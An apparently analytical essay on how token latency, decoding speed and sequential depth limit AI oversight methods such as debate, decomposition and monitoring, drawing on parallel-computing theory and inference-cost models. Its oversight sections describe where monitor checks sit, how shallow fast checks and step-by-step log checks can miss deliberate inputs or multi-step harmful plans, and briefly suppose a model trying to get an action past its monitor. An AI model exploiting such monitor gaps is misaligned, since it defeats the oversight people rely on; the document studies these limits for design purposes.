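# Latency and sequential depth as limits on AI oversight

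## Tokens, delay and price in language models

AI oversight means checking what an AI system writes or does. The checkers can be people, other AI systems or, often, both. Some methods need steps that must follow one another, as when two models argue in turns before a judge, or an agent's action waits until a second model has approved it. Each step adds to the latency, the clock time between asking for something and having it. Latency can therefore rule out a method that everyone could afford. It depends on how a language model produces text and how the companies that run such models share their machines among users.

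### From prompt to reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the next token from the text so far, appends it and runs again on the longer text. Researchers call this autoregressive decoding. The model cannot compute the hundredth token of a reply until it has the ninety-ninth, and adding machines does not remove that dependence. Most commercial models work this way, though *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) notes an exception for diffusion models, which do not build a text strictly token by token.

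The prompt is everything the user or a program sends, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. A language model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because the whole prompt exists before the model starts. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides a request into a wait for a free machine, a "prefill" phase that reads the prompt and produces the first output token, and a "decode" phase that produces the rest one at a time.

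Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. It grows with the prompt. The research institute Epoch AI timed several commercial models with their reasoning switched off, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the measurements fit the curve

time to first token ≈ 0.59 + 11.6x + 10.4x² seconds,

where x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. That gives about 1.2 seconds for 50,000 tokens and about 18 seconds for 850,000. A squared term is what one would expect from the standard Transformer, the design behind most language models, in which each token draws on every token before it, so that doubling the prompt quadruples that part of the computation. Some newer designs avoid most of this. Claude Sonnet 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, showed no clear squared term, and each further 10,000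 tokens added about 0.13 seconds.

Decoding speed is the number of tokens per second that a model adds to a single answer. Engineers often quote its inverse, the time per output token; 10 milliseconds per token equals 100 tokens per second for one user (*Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, 2026). A few years ago, 10 tokens per second counted as fast enough because people do not read much faster. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calls that standard obsolete now that models reason at length and work inside agents, where no person is waiting to read much of the text. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, lists 55 to 69 tokens per second on its page for *Claude Fable 5.1*, an Anthropic model of September 2026, depending on the reasoning effort the user selects.

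### Many users on one machine

Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a machine produces for all its users together. It is easy to confuse with decoding speed, but raising one often lowers the other.

The reason lies in the hardware. To produce one token, a chip must load the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, from its memory, and it then does rather little arithmetic with them. Loading them for a single user wastes most of the chip. Operators therefore batch: they load the weights once and compute the next token for many users in the same step. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest case, one chip and short prompts:

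time per token = max( p·N / B , 2·N·b / C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes each one occupies, B the bytes per second the chip can read from memory, C the arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b the number of users in the batch. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, which does not depend on b. The right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic, which grows with every user. As long as reading takes longer than the arithmetic, adding a user slows nobody down and lowers everyone's share of the machine's cost. The terms are equal at b = p·C / (2B). Beyond that, each extra user makes the others wait longer and saves no money.

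Each user also has a cache, the stored intermediate results for the text so far, and the chip has to read every user's cache at every step. Batching does not let users share these reads, so operators have to trade delay against price rather than simply pick the crossing point. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) fits a latency function to data from graphics chips. In that function, the time per output token rises with batch size, and rises faster when prompts are long. The fit covers batches of up to 64 requests and prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, so it is a better guide to the shape of the trade-off than to its size for the very long prompts of today's agents.

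Epoch AI calculates that an H100, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA, needs about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory once. If each decoding step reads all of it, each user gets at most 42 tokens per second. Serving fifty users in the same step raises total throughput to 2,100 tokens per second, but each user still gets 42. Total throughput therefore doesn't measure how long one user waits for an answer.

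Sharing chips among customers also makes the delay uneven. When prefill and decode run on the same chips, one customer's long prompt can hold up replies already being generated for others. This is one reason some operators run the two phases on separate machines.

### How long one call takes

For a single call to a model the sum is short:

duration = time to first token + (tokens written / decoding speed) + tool time

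The first term includes queueing, the wait before a machine starts on the request. NVIDIA's *Metrics*, a guide to measuring these systems, counts queueing, prompt reading and network delay as parts of the time to first token, so adding a separate item for queueing to a figure measured that way counts it twice. Tool time is the time the model spends waiting for something outside itself, such as a web search or a test program.

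At 80 tokens per second, a reply of 500 tokens, about three quarters of a printed page, takes 500 / 80 = 6.25 seconds to write. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* commits to more than that speed for GPT-5.6 Sol in its faster paid service, for enterprise customers and with a 99% target. With a prompt of 50,000 tokens, the time to first token is about 1.2 seconds, so the whole call takes about 7.5 seconds if no tools are used. An agent that has to run a 30-second test before answering takes 30 seconds longer.

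Whether the time to first token or the time per token matters more depends mostly on how much the model writes. In a 2024 record of requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud that Agrawal and colleagues analysed, the median reply was 8 tokens for coding and 41 for conversation. At 80 tokens per second, those replies take a tenth of a second and half a second to write, so the time to first token could easily be the larger part of the wait. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) notes that, in the limit, only the time to first token counts for very short replies and only the time per token for very long ones. A checker that answers with the single word "allowed" therefore takes far less time than one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, even if both are the same model.

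Reasoning models add delay because they write out long working before the answer, and the user waits for all of it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model, released in September 2026 and since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 3.07 seconds to reach the first token of its answer at the lowest effort setting, 5.91 at the default and 200.35 at the highest. At the roughly 45 tokens per second listed on the same page, the model would write about 9,000 tokens of working in 200 seconds.

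Published speeds need checking before they are used to calculate delay. The Internet-Draft *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026) states that no standard vocabulary exists and that benchmarks use "latency" and "tokens per second" inconsistently. For example, according to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's "output speed" has, since 3 November 2026, been the number of tokens divided by the full duration of the request, including the time to first token. This figure is sensible for comparing services, but it is no longer decoding speed, so someone who divides the token count by it and then adds the time to first token will overstate the delay.

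### What a price per million tokens covers

Companies that sell access to models mostly charge by the token, at a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Input still cached from an earlier request costs $0.40 per million tokens because the model doesn't have to process it again.

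At those prices, a call with 50,000 fresh input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 40 cents for the prompt and 2 cents for the reply, so the prompt makes up 95 percent of the bill. In the worked example above, however, a prompt of that length accounted for only about a sixth of the delay, and writing the 500 tokens accounted for nearly all the rest. The two models differ, but this difference between where the money and time go does not depend on the choice of model, because a model reads the prompt's tokens in parallel and writes the reply one token at a time. Caching cuts the prompt's price to 2 cents but does not shorten the 6.25 seconds of writing.

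The price also does not depend on order. Ten 500-token replies cost 20 cents in total to write, whether ten copies of the model write them at once or each reply must wait for the one before. Writing them at once takes about 6 seconds, while writing them one after another takes more than a minute. The two cases differ in sequential depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before.

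McDougall and Sankaralingam object that economists have treated tokens as a commodity with no delivery time. In their model, the value of a call to its buyer contains the factor (L_max − L)^γ, where L is the actual delay, L_max is the longest delay the buyer can tolerate, and γ measures how much the buyer cares about delay. As the delay approaches the limit, the value goes to zero, however good the answer. Sellers already charge according to delay. In OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, eligible background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra cost 30 percent less for customers who accept a two-hour window and 40 percent less for an eight-hour one. "Ultrafast" service costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which introduced the service with GPT-5.6 Sol, advertised up to 750 tokens per second, at which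 500 tokens take two thirds of a second. Buyers can therefore get faster answers, within limits, by paying more for a different product, but a fall in the ordinary price per token does not by itself reduce delay.

### Debate, decomposition and monitoring

In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. After each round, each side may respond to the other. The hope is that a judge who could not have answered the question unaided can still tell which side's case survives attack, because a flaw is easier to recognise once an opponent has pointed it out. The central dispute about the method is whether truth has that advantage. Either way, debate adds delay, because a rebuttal cannot begin until the argument it rebuts is complete.

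Recursive decomposition splits a question that is too hard to check into easier sub-questions, and splits those again if necessary. Separate calls to a model answer the smallest sub-questions, and further calls combine those answers, level by level, into an answer to the original question. A supervisor can then inspect each small step without understanding the whole. Independent sub-questions can run in parallel, but the step that combines their answers has to wait for the slowest one.

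Monitoring is the simplest of these methods and the most common in products. A second system checks what the first one reads, writes or does, and raises an alarm or steps in. The monitor is often a guard model, whose only task is to classify text or actions as allowed or not, but it can also be a large reasoning model or a person. Latency depends as much on its place in the sequence as on its speed, and there are three places to put the monitor.

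A blocking check must finish before the user sees the text or the action runs. Some blocking checks screen the prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that classifiers screened every prompt to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and that a flagged prompt never reached the model. Other blocking checks inspect the model's reply before the user sees it. The Internet-Draft *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026) includes such a check in its description of a typical service and states that each layer adds latency. If the check needs the complete reply, the user in the 500-token example waits 7.5 seconds plus the duration of the check before seeing any text, instead of 1.2 seconds.

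A concurrent check runs while the system keeps working, and can interrupt it. Usually nobody has to wait for the check, but a late alarm comes after some of the text is on the screen or the agent has taken a few more steps. How much that matters depends on whether anyone can undo what has happened.

After-the-fact review begins once the user has seen the text or the action has run. It adds no delay to the product and can take hours, so it can use slow, careful methods such as a long debate. It can catch a pattern of misuse or correct a record, but it cannot prevent an action that has already run, such as the deletion of a database.

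If tokens were free, a developer could run a ten-round debate on every chat reply and have the most thorough reviewer available check every command an agent issues before it runs. Which of these methods would still be too slow, and for which uses?

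## Total work and the longest chain of dependent steps

Computer scientists who design parallel algorithms measure total computation, called work, separately from the longest chain of dependent steps, called depth. Both measures apply to language models with little change.

### Work and sequential depth

Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, define the work W of a procedure as the total number of operations it performs. Its depth D is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before it. They call the ratio W/D the parallelism of the procedure. This ratio is the largest speed-up any number of processors could give.

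Adding 16 numbers with a running total takes 15 additions, and each addition after the first needs the result of the one before, so W and D are both 15. Adding the numbers in pairs takes eight additions at once, then four, then two, then one. W is still 15, but the longest chain, D, is only 4. For a million numbers, the longest chain is 999,999 additions with a running total and 20 with pairing.

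The work and depth of a larger procedure follow from those of its steps. When steps run one after another, their work and depth both add up. When steps run in parallel, their work still adds up, but their combined depth is only that of the deepest step.

Blelloch and Maggs treat work as the usual measure of cost, because a buyer pays roughly for the number of processors multiplied by the time. Depth matters when time is crucial, and their example is a weather forecast, which is useless if it finishes after the weather arrives. Time is similarly crucial for a blocking check on an agent's action, because the action can't proceed until the check finishes.

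The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps in a given run. In the sum of 16 numbers, all the paths are equally long. Calls to a language model vary more in length. One may produce 200 tokens and the next 2,000, so a developer often learns which calls were on the critical path only after the run. Shortening a call that was not on the critical path saves money but doesn't make the run finish sooner.

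### What more processors can do

Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), proved a bound that connects work, depth and time. If every operation takes one unit of time and p processors share the job, the total time T satisfies

W/p ≤ T ≤ D + (W − D)/p

The left-hand inequality holds because p processors can do at most p operations per unit of time. For the right-hand inequality, suppose the processors go through the procedure level by level. The first level holds the operations that need only the original inputs, and each later level holds those whose inputs have just become ready, so there are D levels. A level with s operations takes s/p units of time, rounded up, and the rounding adds at most 1 − 1/p. The total time over all D levels is therefore at most W/p + D(1 − 1/p), which equals D + (W − D)/p.

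With two processors, the four levels of the pairing method take 4, 2, 1 and 1 units of time, for a total of 8. Brent's bound puts the time between 7.5 and 9.5. With eight processors the sum takes 4 units, and with a thousand it still takes 4.

The left-hand side, W/p, shrinks towards zero as p grows, but the running time does not. Once every operation that is ready to run has a processor, extra processors sit idle because the remaining operations depend on results that have not been computed yet. The D operations on the longest chain must run one at a time, so they take D units of time on any number of processors. Princeton University's *parallel schedules* therefore gives the lower limit on running time as the larger of W/p and D.

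Amdahl's law describes the same ceiling with less detail. It divides a job into a share f, which any number of processors can split among themselves, and a remainder that only one can do. The speed-up from p processors is then at most

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/p)

S stays below 1/(1 − f) however large p becomes. A job that is 95 percent parallel can run at most 20 times faster, and one that is half parallel at most twice as fast. The original paper, by the IBM engineer Amdahl (1967), does not include this formula or any other equation. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing were housekeeping that seemed to be sequential. He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that parallel processing could raise throughput to at most five to seven times the sequential rate.

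This limit also applies to teams of language-model agents. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents 20 programming subtasks, assigned in advance. In one version 18 of the subtasks were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third 16 depended on one another. Extra agents sped up the first version most and the third hardly at all. The first version was 90 percent parallel, so Amdahl's formula allows five agents a speed-up of about 3.6. The teams mostly stayed below the limit for their size on this version, with a typical speed-up of 2.19 across team sizes. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone did not fall significantly short of the limit.

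Part of such a shortfall comes from the time processors spend communicating, which Brent's bound ignores. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *SquidAgent* that systems of several agents often run slower than a single agent, partly because the workers have to rebuild context that the coordinating agent already has. They recommend running steps in parallel only if the critical path plus such overheads takes less time than running the steps in order.

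Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. Someone with spare machines can take on a larger job instead, and the serial share of the total may then shrink. A review could cover 2,000 documents in the time it used to take to cover 20. That may be very useful, but it doesn't finish the original 20 any sooner.

### Two procedures at the same price

Suppose two oversight procedures each generate 10,000 tokens, with each reply decoded at 100 tokens per second. The first generates 20 independent pieces of 500 tokens each, and the second generates a single chain in which every token depends on the ones before it. If each token counts as one operation, W is 10,000 for both, while D is 500 for the first and 10,000 for the second. The table leaves out the time to first token and any queueing.

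| Replies written at once | 20 independent pieces | Single chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 4 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 20 | 5 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 100 seconds |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price, writing the tokens costs 40 cents in either case. If the price falls tenfold, both cost 4 cents, but the times stay at 5 and 100 seconds. A tenfold rise in decoding speed would cut the times to half a second and 10 seconds.

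The fast procedure is also easy to slow down. Adding one closing step of 500 tokens that reads and combines all 20 pieces increases the work by 5 percent but doubles the time to 10 seconds. If there is no closing step but one of the pieces runs to 1,500 tokens, the critical path goes through that piece and the procedure takes 15 seconds.

### Where the depth comes from

A long chain of dependent steps can come from the problem itself, from the protocol someone has chosen for solving it, or from the way the model writes. The developer can control all but the first.

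The running total takes 15 steps in a row because of the protocol; addition itself doesn't require them. Even some procedures that seem much more sequential can be done in fewer consecutive steps. In a list of 1,000 items where each item records only where the next one is, following the pointers one at a time from the first item to the last takes 999 moves. Blelloch and Maggs describe a faster technique called pointer jumping, in which every item at once replaces its pointer with the pointer of the item it points to. Each step doubles the reach of the pointers, so after ten steps they all lead to the end of the list. This requires more total work, roughly 10,000 operations instead of 999.

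The bottleneck in a parallel protocol tends to be the step that combines the results, as mergesort illustrates. Mergesort splits a list in two, sorts the halves separately and merges them. The two sorts can run in parallel, but if the merge goes through the items one by one, the depth still grows in proportion to the length of the list. Blelloch and Maggs identify the merge as the bottleneck, and parallel merging removes most of the depth. An oversight method that combines many separate findings into one verdict is prone to the same bottleneck.

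The sequential depth of oversight also depends partly on the choice of protocol. A developer who wants 20 contracts checked for a forbidden clause can have one model read them in order, carrying its notes along, or give each contract to a separate copy of the model. Reading them in order adds depth for no benefit if the contracts are unrelated, but the problem requires some of that depth if a clause in one contract changes the meaning of another.

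A language model writes one token at a time, which adds sequential depth even when neither the problem nor the protocol requires it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares reading and writing in a model with 96 layers, the stages of computation that each token passes through in turn. The model can process 32,768 existing tokens together in 96 steps, one per layer. To write the same number of tokens, it must repeat those 96 steps for each one, for a total of 3,145,728 steps. If a model gives 20 unrelated verdicts in one reply, it therefore can't write the twentieth until it has written the other 19, even though the twentieth doesn't depend on them.

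Yet a model also needs written tokens to get through a long chain of reasoning. A forward pass, the computation that produces one token, has limited depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on that depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, counted in simple operations such as additions and multiplications. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 operations. If a problem needs a longer chain than the bound allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

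The length of a chain of dependent steps can limit what a checker is able to judge when it answers with a single word. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies deduction from if-then rules. Suppose that A is true, that A implies B, and that A and B together imply C. The checker can't apply the last rule until it has established B. Assuming each layer performs one such step, a model can't reliably judge a chain with more steps than it has layers unless it writes out some of its reasoning. A fast guard model gets some of its speed from skipping that writing, so it can perform fewer dependent steps.

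### Problems that may not parallelise

Depth inherent in a problem is the hardest kind to establish, because it requires showing that no method can avoid it. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, starts from the class P, the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Theorists use P as a rough approximation of the problems that are feasible to solve.

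Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (2009), in *An Introduction to Parallel Computation and P-Completeness Theory*, call an algorithm feasible and highly parallel if its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size and it needs only a polynomial number of processors. They call a problem inherently sequential if it is feasible but has no such algorithm.

The circuit value problem is the standard candidate for a problem in P that parallel computing can't greatly speed up. The task is to find the output of the last gate in a circuit, given a diagram of its connected logic gates and a string of inputs. Evaluating the gates in order takes about as many steps as there are gates, so the problem is in P. It is also P-complete, meaning that a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. A highly parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give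 a highly parallel method for every problem in P, from deduction with if-then rules to planning. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (1995), a book by Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, reports that algorithm designers have failed to find such a method for any P-complete problem.

Their failure supports the belief, held by most theorists, that some problems in P do not parallelise, but nobody has proved it, and the available tools are weak. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) notes that researchers still cannot prove, for any explicit function, that a circuit of logarithmic depth needs more than a linear number of gates. Even that would be a far weaker result than one about every circuit of polynomial size. Beliefs that rest on decades of failed attempts can also turn out wrong. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts how, within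 a few weeks in October 2026, researchers refuted several core conjectures about the running time of well-studied problems. Those conjectures concerned total work rather than depth, so their refutation does not overturn the belief about parallel computation, though it may weaken it slightly.

The theory also sorts problems too coarsely for product design. Depths of log n and (log n)² both count as highly parallel, but for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the second takes 16 to 20 times as long, according to *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026). That difference matters for a voice assistant that has only a second to respond.

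### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply this theory to machine learning. They call a problem parallel if it belongs to the complexity class TC, and inherently serial if it doesn't. TC contains the problems solvable by circuits whose width is polynomial in the input size and whose depth grows as a power of the logarithm of that size. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The argument depends on the unproven assumption that TC is smaller than P.

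They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. A standard Transformer that runs for a fixed number of forward passes cannot solve such problems in general, but it can if it writes out a chain of reasoning that grows with the problem. They prove a similar limit for diffusion models under certain conditions.

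The four cases are not equally well supported. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state by a fixed local rule. The rule for one such automaton, Rule 110, has only eight entries, yet theorists have proved that it can simulate any computer program. If the assumption about TC holds, there is no general shortcut for computing its state far in the future. The argument about many-body mechanics is similar, because a computer could in principle be built from colliding billiard balls.

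The argument is weaker for mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues observe that the solution to a school word problem forms a graph of dependent calculations, which resembles the circuit value problem, a P-complete problem. But this resemblance does not make the word problem hard to parallelise, and a word problem with six calculations has a depth of at most six.

They also cite experiments in which longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting at the same total number of tokens. In majority voting, a model answers many times independently and the most common answer is selected. The experiments are good evidence against voting as a substitute for long reasoning, but weaker evidence against parallel methods that divide a problem up, because voting makes every copy solve the whole problem from the beginning.

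A later result on AI agents fits the hypothesis better. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that overall success rates rise linearly with the logarithm of the serial token budget. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points and, at a fixed decoding speed, doubles the longest possible writing time. Each individual task, however, has a fairly narrow range of lengths at which agents succeed, which would explain why many short attempts in parallel do not replace one long attempt.

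Liu and colleagues limit their argument to the general case, which in complexity theory means the worst case. Even if a problem is inherently serial, a parallel algorithm may handle most of the instances that people meet in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and a parallel method may find one. For problems harder than P, the total amount of computation is usually a bigger obstacle than the need to do it in sequence. Liu and colleagues add that researchers still need to measure how serial real tasks are.

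### How much depth a judge needs

These limits matter more for oversight than for most uses of AI, because an overseer seldom has to solve the whole problem. For example, a reviewer of an agent's next command only has to decide whether to let it run. That decision can be rough, as long as the errors are tolerable and doubtful cases get a longer review.

Even a rough verdict can require a long chain of dependent steps. Liu and colleagues use a known theorem about circuits made of alternating AND and OR gates, which shows that finding the deepest gate that outputs 1 is P-complete, and so is estimating its depth to within any constant factor. From this they construct decision problems in which, on the same assumption about TC, no parallel method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible reward. The problems are artificial, and the result only rules out guarantees that cover every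 instance, so it does not apply to a developer who can tolerate rare bad failures. For a developer who can't, accepting a less accurate check may not make it fast.

An overseer can better save depth when the system under review has recorded its steps. Liu and colleagues mention in passing that a machine can check a given sequence of states and actions in parallel, even if producing it took a long chain of steps. For example, a circuit of 1,000 gates in which each gate waits for the one before takes 1,000 steps to compute its output. If someone supplies the claimed output of every gate, 1,000 checkers can each check one gate's output against its inputs at the same time, and ten more levels of AND gates can combine the results, for a total depth of 11. An agent's log or a written proof can also serve as this record. The method needs a complete and accurate record, and because it checks each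 step separately, it would miss a plan whose steps are harmless individually but do damage in combination.

Without a record of the steps, the overseer may have to work through them itself. Predicting exactly what a program will do can take as many dependent steps as running it, so a check that blocks the program until the prediction is ready can double the wait. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing serial problems with coarser ones that are still useful. Here, the overseer could check whether the program has permission to delete files, which doesn't require simulating the program.

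How much an overseer can rely on typical cases depends on who chooses the inputs. Customers who ask an assistant to sort their email do not look for inputs that defeat a shallow check, but an attacker does, and a model trying to get an action past its monitor might, so the worst case matters again. A fast check that catches 99 percent of ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer deliberate ones, and testing it on ordinary traffic will not reveal the difference.

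## Why falling token prices do not bring equal gains in speed

Token prices have fallen steeply, but decoding speed has risen much less, partly because operators keep tokens cheap by serving many users together, which slows the response to each one. A long chain of dependent steps gets faster only if the steps themselves do, so falling prices alone are not a reason to expect slow oversight methods to become practical within a few years.

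### The fall in prices

New frontier models have become cheaper only gradually, so researchers usually measure what it costs to match an older one. In 2025 Epoch AI did this for five standard tests and one ranking by human judges, using the scores of earlier models as thresholds. For each threshold, it kept each model that reached the score more cheaply than any earlier model had. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' prices over time. The slope gives the factor by which the price falls in a year.

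One of the thresholds is GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Reaching it cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and 12 cents in December 2024, when Microsoft released Phi 4, a small model. The fitted price trend falls by a factor of 40 per year. Across all tests and thresholds, the factor ranges from 9 to 900, with a median of 50. The fastest trends all start after January 2024, and a trend could be fitted to as few as four prices. Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write so many more tokens that their price per token is a poor measure of what an answer costs.

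In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate a slower decline, with the price of a given level of performance falling by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. They give three reasons for the difference. They measured the price of running a whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens used by models that have low token prices but need far more tokens. Their data start in April 2024 and miss the first years of the market. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The start date is the least convincing reason, because Epoch AI found faster declines, with a median factor of 200 per year, when it excluded data from before 2024.

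The rate of decline also varies widely around the average. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 per year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and by a factor of 1.7 in the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, they had too little data to rule out zero change.

Gundlach and colleagues recorded only the lowest price for each model, to keep the trade-off between price and delay out of their results. For questions of delay, this choice matters more than the exact rate at which prices fell, because their trend tracks the price of the cheapest tokens available, however slowly they arrive.

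### The rise in speed

No comparable study of speed seems to exist. The closest thing to a time series is Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, which charts output speed over time for models above fixed levels of capability. The firm's current measure of output speed, used in the chart, includes the time to first token.

In their talk *Trends Across the AI Frontier*, the firm's founders, Hill-Smith and Cameron (2025), reported that GPT-4 produced about 40 tokens per second in 2023 and that two years later customers could get comparable capability at over 300. The price of that capability fell more than a hundredfold over about the same period. On average, speed rose by a factor of about 2.7 per year, while the price fell by a factor of at least 10.

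This comparison is rough because it uses only two points in time and Cameron gave the first speed from memory. The fastest offer in 2025 also may not have been the cheapest, so perhaps no single customer got both gains in full.

Speed has changed far less for the most capable models. Claude Fable 5.1 runs at 55 to 69 tokens per second, compared with 40 for GPT-4. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a developer who wants the best available model as an overseer has clearly not gained a sevenfold increase in speed.

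The gap between price and speed gains matters most when developers spend their savings on more oversight. For example, a single chain of 10,000 tokens that costs 40 cents takes 100 seconds at 100 tokens per second. If prices fall tenfold and speed rises 2.7 times, the same chain costs 4 cents and takes 37 seconds. But a developer who still spends 40 cents could run a chain of 100,000 tokens, which takes 370 seconds. At a constant budget, the wait for the longest affordable chain grows by the price factor divided by the speed factor, which here is 10 / 2.7, or about 3.7.

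### What large batches cost the user

Each extra user in a batch adds a cache to read and data for the chips to exchange, so the trade-off between speed and price can be steep. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) report that, in one configuration, raising each user's decoding speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. An hour of chip time costs the same either way, so tokens that arrive about ten times faster cost about thirty times as much to produce.

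A speed-cost frontier shows the lowest cost per token that any arrangement of the same hardware and software can reach at each decoding speed. Better chips or software move the whole frontier, which can give customers cheaper tokens, faster ones or some of both. An operator can also cut prices without technical progress by moving along the frontier to larger batches, but customers then wait longer. Customers can't tell from the posted price alone which of these has happened.

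Long prompts limit how much batching can save. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, working with a text of 100,000 tokens. To write each new token, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache per user, and with more than about seven users the caches take up more memory than the model's weights. At $2 per chip-hour, reading the caches costs about $6 per million tokens generated, however large the batch. A monitor that reads an agent's long log before each verdict faces a similar cost, though newer designs reduce it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, stores about a sixth as much cache per token of text.

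### Erdil's model of speed and cost

Erdil's 2025 model calculates the speed-cost frontier from the design of a language model and the properties of the chips. Erdil divides the time for one forward pass into four components:

- arithmetic, the time the chips spend adding and multiplying
- memory, the time they take to load weights and caches
- network transfer, which grows with the amount of data the chips send each other
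- fixed delays, such as the time to start a program on a chip or to open an exchange between chips, which do not depend on the amount of data

One common type of exchange between chips takes 30 microseconds on an eight-chip NVIDIA machine, even for a single byte. The total time is less than the sum of its four parts, because a chip can load data while it calculates. The model then searches many batch sizes and ways of dividing the work among chips to find the cheapest arrangement for each speed.

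Without the fixed delays, an operator could quadruple the speed for every doubling of the cost per token, and do so again and again by adding chips. A simplified version of the model shows why that fails. It assumes short prompts and unlimited network capacity, so that only memory and fixed delays matter:

time per token = 2·L·k·h·(√G − 1) + p·N / (G·B)

G is the number of chips that share one copy of the model, L the number of layers, k the number of exchanges per layer (four in a standard Transformer), and h the time one message takes between neighbouring chips, about a microsecond. As before, N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight and B the bytes per second each chip can read. The right-hand term is the time to read the weights, which shrinks as more chips share the work. The left-hand term is the time for the exchanges, which grows as the operator adds chips because each exchange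 passes results twice around a ring of √G chips.

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, serves as an example. With two bytes per weight and H100 chips, the formula gives these times:

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanges | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 11.2 ms | 89 |
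| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |

The single chip is hypothetical, since the model would not fit in its memory. Adding the first few chips increases speed greatly, but speed peaks at about 235 tokens per second with 26 chips, and 100 chips generate tokens more slowly than 26. Spending more cannot raise that maximum with this model, these chips and this way of running them.

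At the optimum, the time per token of a large model is approximately

3 · (L·k·h)^(2/3) · (p·N/B)^(1/3)

Memory bandwidth, B, appears under a cube root, so doubling it raises the top speed by only 26 percent. Model size, N, has a stronger effect because larger models also have more layers. If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of N, as Erdil assumes from published models, the minimum time per token grows as N^(1/6) · N^(1/3), which is the square root of N. A model with four times as many weights therefore runs at half the speed.

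This rule fits the data surprisingly well, given how crude its derivation is. Google's engineers got PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights down to 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling the smallest model's time by the square root of the number of weights predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Both rules apply when prompts are short and the model uses all its weights for every token. With long prompts, memory bandwidth matters more, because the chips spend much of their time reading caches.

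Erdil points out that the simplified model underestimates the cost of speed. It puts the fastest setting at only three times the minimum cost per token. In practice, network capacity is limited and operators have to shrink their batches to go faster, so the cost per token rises much more steeply with speed. The thirtyfold cost that SemiAnalysis measured is consistent with this explanation.

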